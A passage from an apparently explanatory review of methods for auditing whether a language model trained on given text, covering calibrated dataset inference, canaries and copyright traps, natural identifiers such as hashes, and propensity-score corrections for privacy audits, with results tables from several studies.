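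Ordinary dataset inference still gave false positives despite a low AUC. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on text from the Pile, with the generated endings as the held-out set, the p-value was below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the suspect set.

### Separating the effect of training from the effect of generation

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a calibration step, adapting an idea from PANORAMIA, a method for privacy audits. The step uses two classifiers trained to distinguish generated endings from real ones. The first uses only the text. The second, called the combined classifier, also uses the audited model's membership scores for the ending, such as its loss and Min-K%. They trained both classifiers on 1,000 of the pairs and tested them on the other 1,000.

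Each classifier gives the probability that an ending is generated. For every pair in the test half, the auditor computes

gap = probability for the generated ending − probability for the real ending.

A larger gap means the classifier separates the two endings better. The null hypothesis is that the combined classifier's average gap is no larger than the text-only classifier's. If a one-sided t-test rejects this at p < 0.05, the auditor concludes that the model trained on the suspect set.

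Suppose the text-only classifier gives the generated endings an average probability of 0.54 and the real ones 0.50, a gap of 0.04. The combined classifier gives them 0.57 and 0.48, a gap of 0.09. The method attributes the gap of 0.04 to machine generation and treats the additional 0.05 as evidence of training.

The calibration also has to keep the combined classifier from using the membership scores to detect machine-written text. If the audited model has trained on neither set, the generated endings will often have the lower loss because they are simpler. The classifier could learn this and get better at separating real endings from generated ones for a reason unrelated to training. Training on the real endings would lower their loss, so Zhao and colleagues force the weight of every membership score to be positive. A low loss can then count only as a sign that an ending is real.

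This protection doesn't help when a score is higher for generated text than for unseen human text, because a positive weight lets the combined classifier use the difference. The zlib score was higher for generated text in the GPT-Neo experiment. In such cases, the method depends on the text-only classifier detecting the same difference, so that the difference cancels out.

That condition is hard to meet, because the audited model has trained on billions of words and may detect differences that the text-only classifier, a two-layer network trained on 2,000 short texts, cannot. Zhao and colleagues also tried larger classifiers, including a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and none separated the endings better than the small one. This is some reassurance, although the larger classifiers may have had too little training data to learn the difference.

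### Results on the Pile and on the blog

The calibrated method gave the right result for both sets of the blogger's posts. The p-value was 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not.

Zhao and colleagues then tested it on 16 subsets of the Pile, including computer code, court opinions and the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They used a Pythia model of about a billion parameters, with training text as members and the Pile's validation and test text as non-members. At the 0.05 threshold, the method was correct in all 32 cases.

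| Source | p-value for members | p-value for non-members |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | below 0.001 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| US court opinions | below 0.001 | 0.09 |
| GitHub code | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| European Parliament | below 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Stack Exchange | below 0.001 | 0.06 |

The paper's text states that every non-member set had a p-value above 0.1, but its table shows lower values for the last four sources here. At Maini and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, the method would have produced four false positives in 16.

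A valid test would produce one or two p-values below 0.1 among 16 by chance, so four is not alarming in itself. But the margin between members and non-members is narrow. The membership scores raised the classifier's AUC from 0.514 to 0.539 for the unused court opinions, and only from 0.560 to 0.568 for the Wikipedia text that the model had trained on.

Some of the low p-values recurred in tests on other sizes of Pythia. The p-value for the unused court opinions was 0.07 on one larger model and 0.05 on two others. Those tests used the same source, so they are not independent evidence, but a consistent difference between the real and generated court opinions would produce this pattern.

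An outside auditor also could not easily choose the outlier-removal ratios used in the tests on different model sizes. To limit the influence of extreme values, Zhao and colleagues removed outliers at a ratio of 0.2 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.01 for the largest, with other values in between. They do not explain how they chose these ratios. An auditor of a commercial model would have no known members on which to tune them, and trying several until one gave a significant result would make false positives more likely.

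### What happens when the generator is poor

Zhao and colleagues tested their method with one part removed or replaced at a time. The p-value was 1.0 for both members and non-members when they generated text in any of the other ways, did not cut and shuffle the documents, or did not compare endings of the same openings. In each case, the text-only classifier recognised the generated text so easily that the small effect of training did not improve the separation. Without the positive weights, the method still gave the right answers, but less clearly.

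These tests suggest that a poor generator leads to missed detections rather than false accusations. If so, an auditor could safely act on a low p-value, but a high one would be weak evidence about whether the model had trained on the text. An independent test suggests that acting on a low p-value is less safe than these results imply.

Zarzecki and colleagues applied the method to Common Crawl pages, European Parliament proceedings, Hacker News and Stack Exchange, using four sizes of Pythia and both training and test text from the Pile. They used only 2,000 documents from each set, to see whether the method would work on a collection the size of a typical benchmark. It failed to detect the training text in any of the 16 combinations of source and model. It also gave a false positive on all four models for the Hacker News posts they had not trained on. The researchers counted a p-value below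 0.1 as a detection, but these four p-values were all below 0.05, and the lowest was 0.006.

The generated text in this test was easy to recognise. The text-only classifier had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, and adding the membership scores raised the AUC for the unused Hacker News posts from 0.90 to 0.93. The models had not trained on those posts, so the gain must have come from signs of machine-written text that the text-only classifier had missed.

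Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with the generated sets that Zhao and colleagues had released, whose generator had trained on nearly all the text in each source. The text-only AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the false positives disappeared. The method now detected 7 of the 16 member sets. It still missed Common Crawl and Stack Exchange on every model, although it had detected both in the original experiments.

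| Generated endings | Members detected | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From 2,000 documents | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Released by Zhao and colleagues | 7 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The researchers conclude that the method needs enough text to train a good generator. Their first test also used 128-token endings, at least four times as long as the original ones, which may have made the generated text easier to recognise. The comparison does not show how much of the failure came from the longer endings and how much from the smaller training set.

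An auditor can at least check the text-only AUC before looking at the result. If that AUC is 0.8 or 0.9, neither a high nor a low p-value is very reliable. Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing the passage length that gives the lowest text-only AUC.

### How much text the method needs

When the passages are short, each membership score is based on only 16 or 32 tokens, roughly one sentence. Endings this short contain little evidence of training, so the auditor needs many of them. In the original experiments, the signal became reliable at around 1,000 pairs.

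The amount of text the method needs is a serious limitation for individual authors. A 100,000-word novel contains about 130,000 tokens, or about 2,000 passages of 64 tokens. The test alone would use nearly all of these, leaving almost none for training the generator. Passages of 32 tokens would double the number but halve the text in each ending. The method is better suited to a newspaper's archive or a blog with more than a thousand posts. Zarzecki and colleagues could not run it on the test questions of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, because there were too few.

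The auditor also has to fine-tune a separate generator for each collection. The training data of Llama 3 is not public, and it may include the suspect text. If the generator has memorised a passage, it may write the real ending instead of a new one. The supposed non-member would then be a copy of the suspect text, and the more often this happened, the more likely the audit would be to miss that a model was trained on that text. An auditor can reduce this risk by discarding generated endings that match the originals, or by using a generator whose training data ends before the author published the work.

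## When can non-members be drawn from exactly the right distribution?

Random strings can be drawn from exactly the right distribution, whereas a generator that writes prose can only approximate the suspect text. Anyone who knows the rule behind a random serial number can use it to produce more, and no classifier can tell the new ones from the old. Zhang and colleagues argue that an auditor can prove the false-positive rate of a membership test on a commercial model only in cases like this.

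### What a false-positive rate should measure

Their argument starts with a definition. Suppose a developer has collected an author's article and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. If the article goes, a membership test should not flag it. Training involves chance, so the remaining data could produce many slightly different models, and the test might wrongly flag the article on some of them:

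true FPR = the probability that the test flags this article, over all the models that training without it could produce.

To estimate this, an auditor would have to train many models without the article, which no outsider can do for a commercial model. Auditors therefore compute something else:

measured FPR = the share of other non-members that the test flags on the one model that exists.

The measured rate is computed over many texts with one model, so it does not necessarily equal the true rate, which is defined over many models for a single text.

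Zhang and colleagues use an example they call the "bad" model to show how far an estimated false positive rate (FPR) can be from the true one. Suppose that a model trained without the article has a loss on it of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on the randomness in training. On every other non-member, the loss is always 1. The test flags any text with a loss below 0.5. An auditor who runs it on the other non-members gets no false positives and reports an FPR of 0, but the true FPR for the article is one half.

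Using non-members that more closely resemble the members would not necessarily help, because the odd text may look just like the rest. But the example is deliberately extreme, and pooling hundreds of texts would largely average out a model's quirks on individual texts. Pooling does not remove distribution shift, which remains the more serious problem in practice.

### The rank test

The way out is to make the published text itself the result of a random draw. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. Any of the billion possible numbers could have been in the article, so the numbers not drawn are perfect non-members. The auditor computes the model's loss on the article's number and on all the alternatives, sorts them from lowest to highest, and accuses the developer if the real number is among the first k. Zhang and colleagues prove that

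FPR ≤ k / (number of candidates).

At most k candidates can occupy the first k places in a model's ranking. The site was equally likely to draw any candidate, so if the model's training did not depend on which number the site drew, the chance that it drew one of those k is at most k divided by the number of candidates. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all the models that training could have produced.

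The "bad" model does not raise the FPR here. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the model behaves oddly on one of them. An auditor who published that one would get a false positive about half the time, but the chance of drawing it was only 1 in 1,000, and the overall FPR is still k/1,000.

The auditor can draw 999 fresh numbers by the same rule and rank the real number among the 1,000, instead of scoring all billion. The draw must not influence the model in any other way, so a meaningless number works better than a hero's name that other websites will repeat.

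Several strings give much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a collection contains 20 random identifiers, and the auditor counts how many rank in the top tenth of their candidates. If the model has seen none of them, each has a 10% chance, so the auditor expects two. The probability of eight or more is about 0.0004. This calculation requires the ranks to be independent, which they are if the identifiers were drawn separately, even if they appear on the same page. Passages from the same blog post, by contrast, tend to be easy or hard to predict together.

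### Strings planted before training

Researchers call a string planted for this purpose a *canary*. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced the ranking method to measure how much neural networks memorise. In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a network on it. Of the billion possible endings, the network gave the planted one the highest probability. The second most probable ending differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

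Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, turned the idea into a test for rights holders, who add the same secret random string to every document in a collection and later compare the model's loss on that string with its loss on freshly drawn strings. In experiments with small models, adding the string to more documents improved detection up to about 200 documents, but little beyond that. Longer strings also worked better, because the average loss over many random characters varies less from string to string. The signal weakened as the rest of the training data grew, but much less in a model with 410 million parameters than in one with 70 million.

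Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested planted text in a more realistic training run. The name comes from mapmakers who drew fictitious streets to catch copyists. The researchers had a language model write trap sequences, inserted them into 7,500 public-domain books, and had the books included in the three trillion tokens used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For non-members, they generated more sequences in the same way and left them out. These are the AUCs of a score that compares the model's loss with a reference model's:

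| Length of the trap | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Existing tests on whole books without traps did barely better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524. Traps improved on this only when they were long and recurred very often. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for those with the most predictable wording to about 0.8 for those with the least predictable.

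Printing the same odd paragraph 1,000 times in a novel would be unacceptable to its author, but a website can hide the copies in code that browsers don't display. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler still collected a trap hidden this way. Deduplication could then remove the repeated copies. To avoid this, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly, but concedes that a developer who knew about traps and wanted to remove them could do so.

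Owners who don't want to add strings can randomise the wording instead. With *STAMP Your Content* (2025), an owner publishes one watermarked rephrasing of a text and keeps others private for comparison. Like canaries, this method only works for text the owner has not yet published.

### Randomness that is already there

Some published data contains a random choice made for reasons unrelated to auditing. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions in a benchmark. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. Shuffled versions are then non-members from exactly the right distribution, with the same questions and words. A test that compares the original order with m shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so the paper also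 presents a version that splits the benchmark into 50 pieces, compares each piece with its own shuffles and pools the results.

Oren and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks. The test gave p-values close to zero for benchmarks that occurred at least ten times in the training data. The guarantee requires the published order to be arbitrary. If a benchmark's makers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, a model might assign the published order a higher probability without having trained on it. Oren and colleagues avoided this by shuffling their benchmarks before training, but an outside auditor has to rely on the order the makers chose.

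Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, used natural identifiers, which are random strings that occur in ordinary text. Most are cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that a program computes from a file. The common types have fixed lengths, such as 32 characters for MD5, 40 for SHA-1 and 128 for SHA-512, and each character is a digit or a letter from a to f. Other natural identifiers are shortened web links, wallet addresses for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and the long serial numbers that programmers give to parts of Java programs.

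For example, a web page about children's parties contains a picture whose file name is an MD5 hash. The researchers copied the passage and replaced only the hash's 32 characters with random ones in the same format, so the topic, date and style stayed the same. The original hash is determined by the file rather than drawn at random, but nobody can guess it without computing it from the file. For a model that has never encountered it, any other hash would be just as likely.

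Rossi and colleagues searched two public training collections for all of these types except shortened links. They found 30,637 identifiers in the Pile and 23,571 in Dolma, the training data of the first OLMo models. Their distribution is very uneven:

| Source | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| General web pages (Dolma's RefinedWeb) | 16,989 |
| GitHub code (Pile) | 13,182 |
| Stack Exchange (Pile) | 9,862 |
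| Hacker News (Pile) | 2,268 |
| Wikipedia in English (Pile) | 85 |
| US court opinions (Pile) | 15 |
| Enron e-mails (Pile) | 4 |
| Project Gutenberg books (Pile) | 1 |

### Dataset inference with natural identifiers

The audit works as follows:

1. Find the identifiers in the suspect set, and discard repeats and strings that are obviously not random, such as those containing "0123456789".
2. For each real identifier, generate 127 alternatives and put each into a copy of the surrounding passage.
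3. Compute several membership scores for all 128 versions.
4. Train a classifier to combine the scores, always keeping a real identifier and its alternatives together, so that the classifier never ranks a group it has trained on.
5. Rank each real identifier within its group. If the model has not seen the identifiers, every rank from 1 to 128 is equally likely. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from an expected distribution, gives the p-value.

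With 100 identifiers from each source and a threshold of 0.01, the method detected all the training text, including eight collections for each of three Pythia models and seven for OLMo, with no p-value above 0.0031. It produced no false positives in seven tests on unseen text, although two of the p-values were below 0.1.

The combined test gave surprisingly strong results on OLMo's training data, with p-values of 0.0003 or less for all seven collections. No single score had an AUC above 0.519 on that data, and the best score on the unseen collection reached 0.513. With 100 identifiers, a p-value of 0.0001 requires about 72 to rank in the top half of their groups, compared with 50 expected by chance. The classifier must have found a pattern that no individual score shows. The only unseen collection for OLMo had fewer than 100 identifiers, so it was a weak check on whether that pattern came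 from training.

The guarantee also depends on generating the alternatives correctly. In a separate experiment, the researchers swapped capital and small letters in the alternatives. The p-value for identifiers the model had never seen fell from 0.98 to about 10⁻⁵⁴, so a trivial programming error would have produced extremely strong false evidence that the model had trained on them. Making the alternatives two characters too long or too short gave a p-value of 0.054. A blind classifier would easily catch the wrong capitals, and Rossi and colleagues use one to filter their data. They discard a real identifier if the classifier ranks it very high or very low among its alternatives. This removes strings that aren't random, but it also makes the remaining ones slightly more typical than a true random draw.

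Once the identifiers have been found, the method is faster than having a language model write the held-out set. In a test on GitHub code, it took about 22 minutes, while the synthetic-text method of Zhao and colleagues took more than 35 hours. Finding the identifiers took about a week on a large server for collections of trillions of tokens, but it would take much less time for an auditor with a smaller suspect set.

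### Privacy audits with natural identifiers

The same strings can serve as canaries in a privacy audit. Steinke and colleagues had to toss their coins before training, but natural identifiers are already in the data. The auditor tries to pick out each real identifier from c candidates. If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, and ignoring the small allowance delta, the chance of a correct guess is at most

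e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, this limit is 73% with two candidates and about 8% with 32. If the auditor is right more often than the limit, by more than luck can explain, the true ε must be larger.

Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models on 197 identifiers from GitHub code with different levels of protection. For the model with a billion parameters, the audit gave these average lower bounds on ε:

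| ε promised by the training method | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| no protection | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

More candidates raise the bound because lucky guesses become rarer. For the same number of identifiers, the margin the auditor must allow for luck is roughly proportional to 1/√c, where c is the number of candidates, so it is about a quarter as large with 32 candidates as with two. The bounds are still far below the promised values, so the audit could miss a fairly serious error in the protection.

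The experiment also does not fully test the intended use. The researchers had no open model pre-trained with differential privacy, so they trained on the identifiers for 20 passes. An identifier that occurs once among trillions of tokens would affect a model much less. The bound also describes how much random strings leak, and someone's medical history may leak more or less.

### How many identifiers an audit needs

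The number of identifiers an auditor needs depends on how well the model memorised them. Suppose training raises an identifier's chance of ranking in the top tenth from 10% to 15%. The auditor then needs about 400 identifiers to have an 80% chance of detecting this at a false positive rate of 1%. If training raises the chance only to 12%, the auditor needs about 2,400. In the earlier example, eight successes out of 20 would be typical only if training had raised the chance to 40%.

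A single string can be enough for detection if it occurs often in the training data. Wei and colleagues tested hashes from Stack Exchange on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times in its training data. One SHA-512 hash gave an extremely strong signal after only 12 occurrences, while the shorter MD5 hashes needed more than 100. Two hashes with many occurrences gave weak signals because most of those occurrences were in a single document.

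Like most membership tests, these tests need the model's token probabilities. Wei and colleagues also leave open whether the traces remain after the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

### Collections without random strings

The Pile's Gutenberg books contain only one identifier in total, so the method doesn't help most novelists. It suits code, technical forums and large web collections.

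Rossi and colleagues suggest looking for other details that could easily have been different. In the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, a problem about a girl who sells hair clips to 48 friends works equally well with 46 if the answer changes too. They had GPT-5.1 turn problems into templates, filled in new numbers, and fine-tuned a model on one version of each problem. With 100 problems, dataset inference gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶.

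In this experiment, the researchers generated both the suspect versions and the alternatives, so the two matched by design. GSM8K's problem writers did not draw their numbers from a known distribution. They may have preferred 48 because it divides easily, and a model may give it a higher probability for the same reason. An audit of the published problems would therefore lack the guarantee that a hash provides.

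For ordinary prose that is already online, Zhang and colleagues instead recommend extraction, which means showing that the model can reproduce a long passage. They justify this with a similar bound, in which the FPR is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of half a news story, so the bound gives a reason to expect very few false positives but not an exact rate.

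Developers could also remove the identifiers. Rossi and colleagues consider this very difficult because new types keep appearing, and they point out that Dolma still contains thousands of identifiers despite heavy filtering. But Dolma's makers were not trying to defeat an audit. Rossi and colleagues find hashes by searching for strings of the right length and characters, and a developer could use the same search to replace them. The audit would then fail to detect the training text, but it would not lead to a false accusation.

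### From a string to a document

A successful rank test shows that the string was in the model's training data, but it may have come from somewhere other than the suspect document. People use hashes to refer to the same file in different places. One of the identifiers in Dolma comes from a biology paper that cites an archived copy of its software by a 40-character hash. The archive's own page presumably has the same hash, and other papers that used the software may too. If a developer had collected only those other pages, the test could still wrongly suggest that it trained on the biology paper. The MD5 hash of an empty file is even less informative because it appears in error messages all over the web.

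An auditor should therefore search for each identifier and drop any that appears outside the suspect set. The search will miss pages that have since disappeared. Planted canaries largely avoid this problem, though a site that copies the whole article may copy the hidden string too.

Even a string that occurs in only one place is mainly evidence about the text around it. Developers cut documents into pieces and filter them, so a model may have trained on the part of a web page with the hash and not on the rest. Many identifiers from different documents are better evidence that the developer used the collection. Wei and colleagues assume that training data will usually contain either many documents from a site or none, which is plausible for a newspaper's archive but less so for code that thousands of people have copied. If 8 of 20 identifiers rank in the top tenth, the model almost certainly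 trained on some of them, but the test doesn't show which ones, or whether the model trained on the other documents at all. Only random assignment of whole documents would extend the guarantee from the strings to the documents.

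## Can an audit be corrected for a difference that remains?

Medical researchers have the same problem when they cannot run a trial. In a trial, they assign a new drug at random, so the patients who get it differ from those who don't only by chance. In an observational study, they compare patients who happened to take the drug with patients who did not. If those who took it were sicker to begin with, a simple comparison of death rates could make a good drug look harmful. The researchers therefore compare patients of similar age and health, and the result depends on how much information the medical records contain.

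Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, apply this distinction to audits. An audit is a trial when a coin toss decides which texts go into the training data, as in the work of Steinke and colleagues, and an observational study when the auditor compares known members with non-members found elsewhere. The texts correspond to the patients, training to the drug and the membership score to the outcome.

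### Propensity scores and overlap

A text's *propensity score* is the probability that it is a member, judged from its features alone:

π(x) = P(member | features x)

Suppose an audit includes 100 sports reports, of which 80 are members. If nothing else about the reports helps to distinguish members from non-members, each has a propensity score of 0.8. The score depends on how the auditor put the audit together as well as on the text. If the auditor added 60 more non-member sports reports, the score would fall to 0.5.

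Auditors estimate the score with a blind classifier, which needs accurate probabilities as well as a good AUC. For example, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 should be members.

The correction also needs *overlap*, which means that every type of text in the audit includes both members and non-members. If all the sports reports were members, the audit would have no non-member sports reports to compare them with.

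### PANORAMIA

Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), in *PANORAMIA*, developed an early correction of this kind. Their method is for an auditor who knows some of the training data, such as a hospital that contributed records to a shared model. It works as follows:

1. Train a generator on some of the known members, and have it write one non-member for each known member that is left.
2. Train two classifiers to tell real texts from generated ones, as Zhao and colleagues later did for dataset inference. The baseline classifier uses the text alone, and the attack classifier also uses the audited model's loss.
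3. Take fresh pairs of a real and a generated text, and toss a coin to decide which of the two to show the classifiers. Count how often each classifier is right when it calls a text a member.

To turn the counts into an estimate of ε, Kazmi and colleagues assume that the generator is "c-close" to the real data. For every text x,

P(the generator writes x) ≥ e^(−c) × P(x occurs in the real data).

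At c = 1, for example, the generator must produce every real text at least 37% as often as it occurs. It may also write some nonsense, because the condition only sets a minimum.

If the condition holds, the expected share of actual members among the texts the baseline labels as members is at most e^c / (1 + e^c). If the audited model also satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, the limit for the attack classifier is e^(c+ε) / (1 + e^(c+ε)). The method estimates c from the baseline and c + ε from the attack, then subtracts the first estimate from the second to estimate ε.

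The weak point is the estimate of c. The baseline gives only a lower bound on c, and a better classifier might show that c is larger. If so, the subtraction leaves some of the difference between real and generated text in the estimate of ε. Kazmi and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their result is not a true lower bound on the leak. They strengthened the baseline by giving it the loss of a helper model trained on generated data. On one set of images, this raised the estimate of c by up to 1.19, an amount that the audit would otherwise have counted as leakage.

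They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared three estimates of ε:

| Passes over the training text | PANORAMIA | Same attack with real non-members | Audit by Steinke and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 2.82 |
| 75 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 4.71 |
| 150 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 5.73 |

PANORAMIA missed much of the leak here but did not exaggerate it. Some of the gap between its result and that of Steinke and colleagues' method comes from how the two are scored, not from the use of generated text. Their method counts correct guesses about both members and non-members, while PANORAMIA counts only correct guesses that a text is a member.

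The generated text was easy to recognise. The estimate of c was 3.62, which corresponds to a baseline that is correct for about 97.4% of the texts it calls members. After 150 passes, the attack's result corresponded to 99.8%. The estimate of 2.40 depends entirely on the gap between these two percentages, so a small change in the baseline would alter it considerably. If the baseline had reached 98.5%, the estimate would have fallen to about 1.8.

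### Zero-Run auditing

Cebere and colleagues call their method Zero-Run auditing because the auditor never has to train the audited model. It works with any known non-members, whether people or machines wrote them. The auditor runs an ordinary membership test that guesses only on the texts where its confidence is highest, then corrects the number of right guesses in one of two ways.

The *global correction* makes the same deduction for the whole audit. If all propensity scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the features of a text never give better odds than 4 to 1, so they can add at most ln 4 (about 1.39) to the apparent ε. The auditor subtracts that amount. PANORAMIA is a special case of this correction, with c as the deduction.

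This is safe but wasteful. If one type of text has a score of 0.99, the deduction rises to ln 99, about 4.6, even if every other text has a score of 0.5. The auditor can set aside a small share of extreme texts, but this makes the guarantee slightly weaker.

The *pointwise correction* uses each text's own score. It rests on a rule about odds:

odds of membership given the text and the model = odds given the text alone × evidence from the model

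Differential privacy limits the last factor to e^ε, again ignoring the small allowance delta. Suppose that 80% of the texts of some type are members, so the odds from the text alone are 4 to 1. Of the texts of this type that a membership test calls members, 95% are members, so their odds are 19 to 1. Ignoring sampling error, the model must have multiplied the odds by 19/4, so ε is at least ln(19/4), or about 1.56.

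An auditor who ignored the distribution shift would start from even odds and report ln 19, or about 2.94. The extra 1.39 comes from the type of text, not the model. The auditor would also report a leak in a model that revealed nothing, because calling every text of this type a member is right 80% of the time.

An audit usually contains texts with many different scores. To combine them, the method randomly discards some of the correct guesses, especially those that were easy to make from the text alone. In the version that Cebere and colleagues used for their experiments, a correct guess survives with probability

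min(π, 1 − π) / max(π, 1 − π).

The correction keeps every correct guess with a score of 0.5, one in four at 0.8, and only about one in 100 at 0.99. The auditor can then compare the number of guesses kept with the limit for an ordinary audit without distribution shift. The average probability of keeping a guess also shows how much of the audit's evidence remains.

### Keeping the audited model out of the propensity score

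The propensity classifier must not use the audited model's losses or other outputs. Suppose a model has memorised all its training texts and gives each of them a loss near zero. A classifier that used the losses would give every member a propensity score near 1. The correction would then discard almost every correct guess, so the audit would find no leak.

Cebere and colleagues avoided this by using a separate public model to convert each text into 1,024 numbers that represent its content. They trained their propensity classifiers on those numbers and scored each text with a classifier that had not been trained on it.

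If the scores are too close to 0.5, the correction is too small and the audit may report a leak that doesn't exist, whereas scores that are too extreme make the audit weaker but still valid. The researchers therefore refitted each classifier on 600 random resamples of the texts and reported a bound from near the bottom of the resulting range, to allow for the limited number of texts.

### Results on WikiText

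Cebere and colleagues state their results in *Gaussian differential privacy*, which describes the leak with a single number, μ. Under this guarantee, telling whether a particular text was in the training data is at least as hard as telling whether one number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. At μ = 0, the two distributions are identical and you can only guess. At μ = 1, a test with an FPR of 1% can catch at most about 9% of members.

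They first tried the method on simulated data with a known μ of 0.67. They gave the auditor an extra feature that revealed more and more about membership, without changing what the algorithm itself leaked. The uncorrected lower bound eventually rose above 0.67, which a valid bound should almost never do. Both corrected bounds stayed below it. The global correction soon became too conservative to detect much, while the pointwise correction still worked under moderate shifts.

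For the WikiText experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 95,085 passages of 64 tokens each. Following PANORAMIA, they used a separately trained GPT-2 to generate the non-members. Their six propensity classifiers separated real passages from generated ones with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68, and the pointwise correction kept about 60–70% of the evidence. These are the lower bounds on μ at three checkpoints, with the range across the six classifiers:

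| Passes over the training text | Corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.73 |
| 75 | 0.50–0.58 | 1.40 |
| 150 | 0.67–0.76 | 1.86 |

The correction makes a large practical difference. At an FPR of 1%, a μ of 1.86 corresponds to identifying about 32% of members, whereas a μ of 0.67 to 0.76 corresponds to only 5–6%.

The rise from one checkpoint to the next is good evidence that the audit responds to memorisation, because the texts and their propensity scores stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the bounds are correct, because all six classifiers may have missed some trait of generated text that affects the audited model.

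A similar experiment on images is a better check, because the researchers also used real held-out images as non-members. The corrected bounds from generated images started near zero and grew during training. After the first few passes, they stayed below the bounds from the real images, so the correction did not appear to exaggerate the leak.

### When the two sets barely overlap

Cebere and colleagues also describe a case in which the audit detects no leak after correction. The members were Enron e-mails from the Pile, and the non-members came from the TREC spam corpus, which was built to test spam filters. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) had used the same pair to study how much text Pythia models would reproduce. The propensity classifiers separated the two collections with an AUC of about 0.98. In a sample of 15,223 e-mails from each collection, the Enron e-mails provided only as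 much usable evidence as 297 would have if the two collections had fully overlapped, or about 2%. An uncorrected audit would have reported a large leak, but the corrected lower bound on the leak was zero.

A bound of zero means only that this comparison could not show a leak, and the model may still have leaked training data. Cebere and colleagues prove that no method can do better when the two sets have no overlap. Their argument compares two models. The first marks every Enron e-mail as familiar, whether or not it trained on that e-mail. The second does the same but also marks every other text it trained on. Only the second model leaks its training data, but both give identical answers on an audit set in which all the members are Enron e-mails and all the non-members are something else.

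Realistic-looking synthetic data can have the same problem. When the researchers reproduced PANORAMIA's image generator, their classifiers separated its pictures from real ones with AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.98. The correction left enough evidence to be useful only after they built a different generator and selected its best-matching pictures.

A generator may also fail to reproduce the links between texts. Real Enron e-mails repeatedly mention the same colleagues, and replies quote earlier messages. If a generator writes each e-mail separately, each one may look convincing, but the set has no real threads. A genuine held-out e-mail might quote a message from the training data, which would lower the model's loss on it. A synthetic e-mail would usually contain no such quotation, so comparing members with synthetic e-mails could make the members look more memorised than they are. A propensity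 classifier that scores one e-mail at a time might not detect the difference.

Links between members and non-members can cause the opposite error in real data. The wildlife image collection iWildCam contains consecutive photographs of the same animal. If one is in the training data and the next is a non-member, the model may respond to them almost identically, and the audit can miss real memorisation.

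Even an official test set may not be a fair comparison. One iWildCam test set is meant to match the training data and comes from the same cameras, but propensity classifiers still separated the two with AUCs of up to 0.847.

### Reweighting the non-members

Researchers who evaluate membership tests usually want to know how well a test performs on average, which does not require a lower bound on ε. For this purpose, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, keep all the texts and change how much each non-member counts. They give each non-member the weight

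π / (1 − π)

and leave the members alone. In the example with 80 member sports reports and 20 non-members, each non-member gets a weight of 4, so the 20 count as 80. If another type of text had 20 members and 80 non-members, each non-member would get a weight of ¼ and the 80 would count as 20. After weighting, the non-members have the same mix of types as the members. The researchers can then compute the AUC or the TPR at a fixed FPR as usual.

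They tested this on titles of White House press statements. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on half the titles from the Biden administration and used the other half as ideal non-members. A loss-based test had an AUC of about 0.6. When they instead used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, the AUC rose above 0.95, because the two administrations write differently. Reweighting the Trump titles brought the AUC back to about 0.6.

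The recovery is impressive, but it must depend heavily on the few Trump titles that resembled Biden titles. A non-member with a propensity score of 0.99 counts 99 times, so a handful of unusual texts can determine the result. Even and colleagues also offer a version that predicts each non-member's membership score from its features and combines the prediction with the weights. With enough data, this version gives the right answer if either the predictions or the propensity scores are correct.

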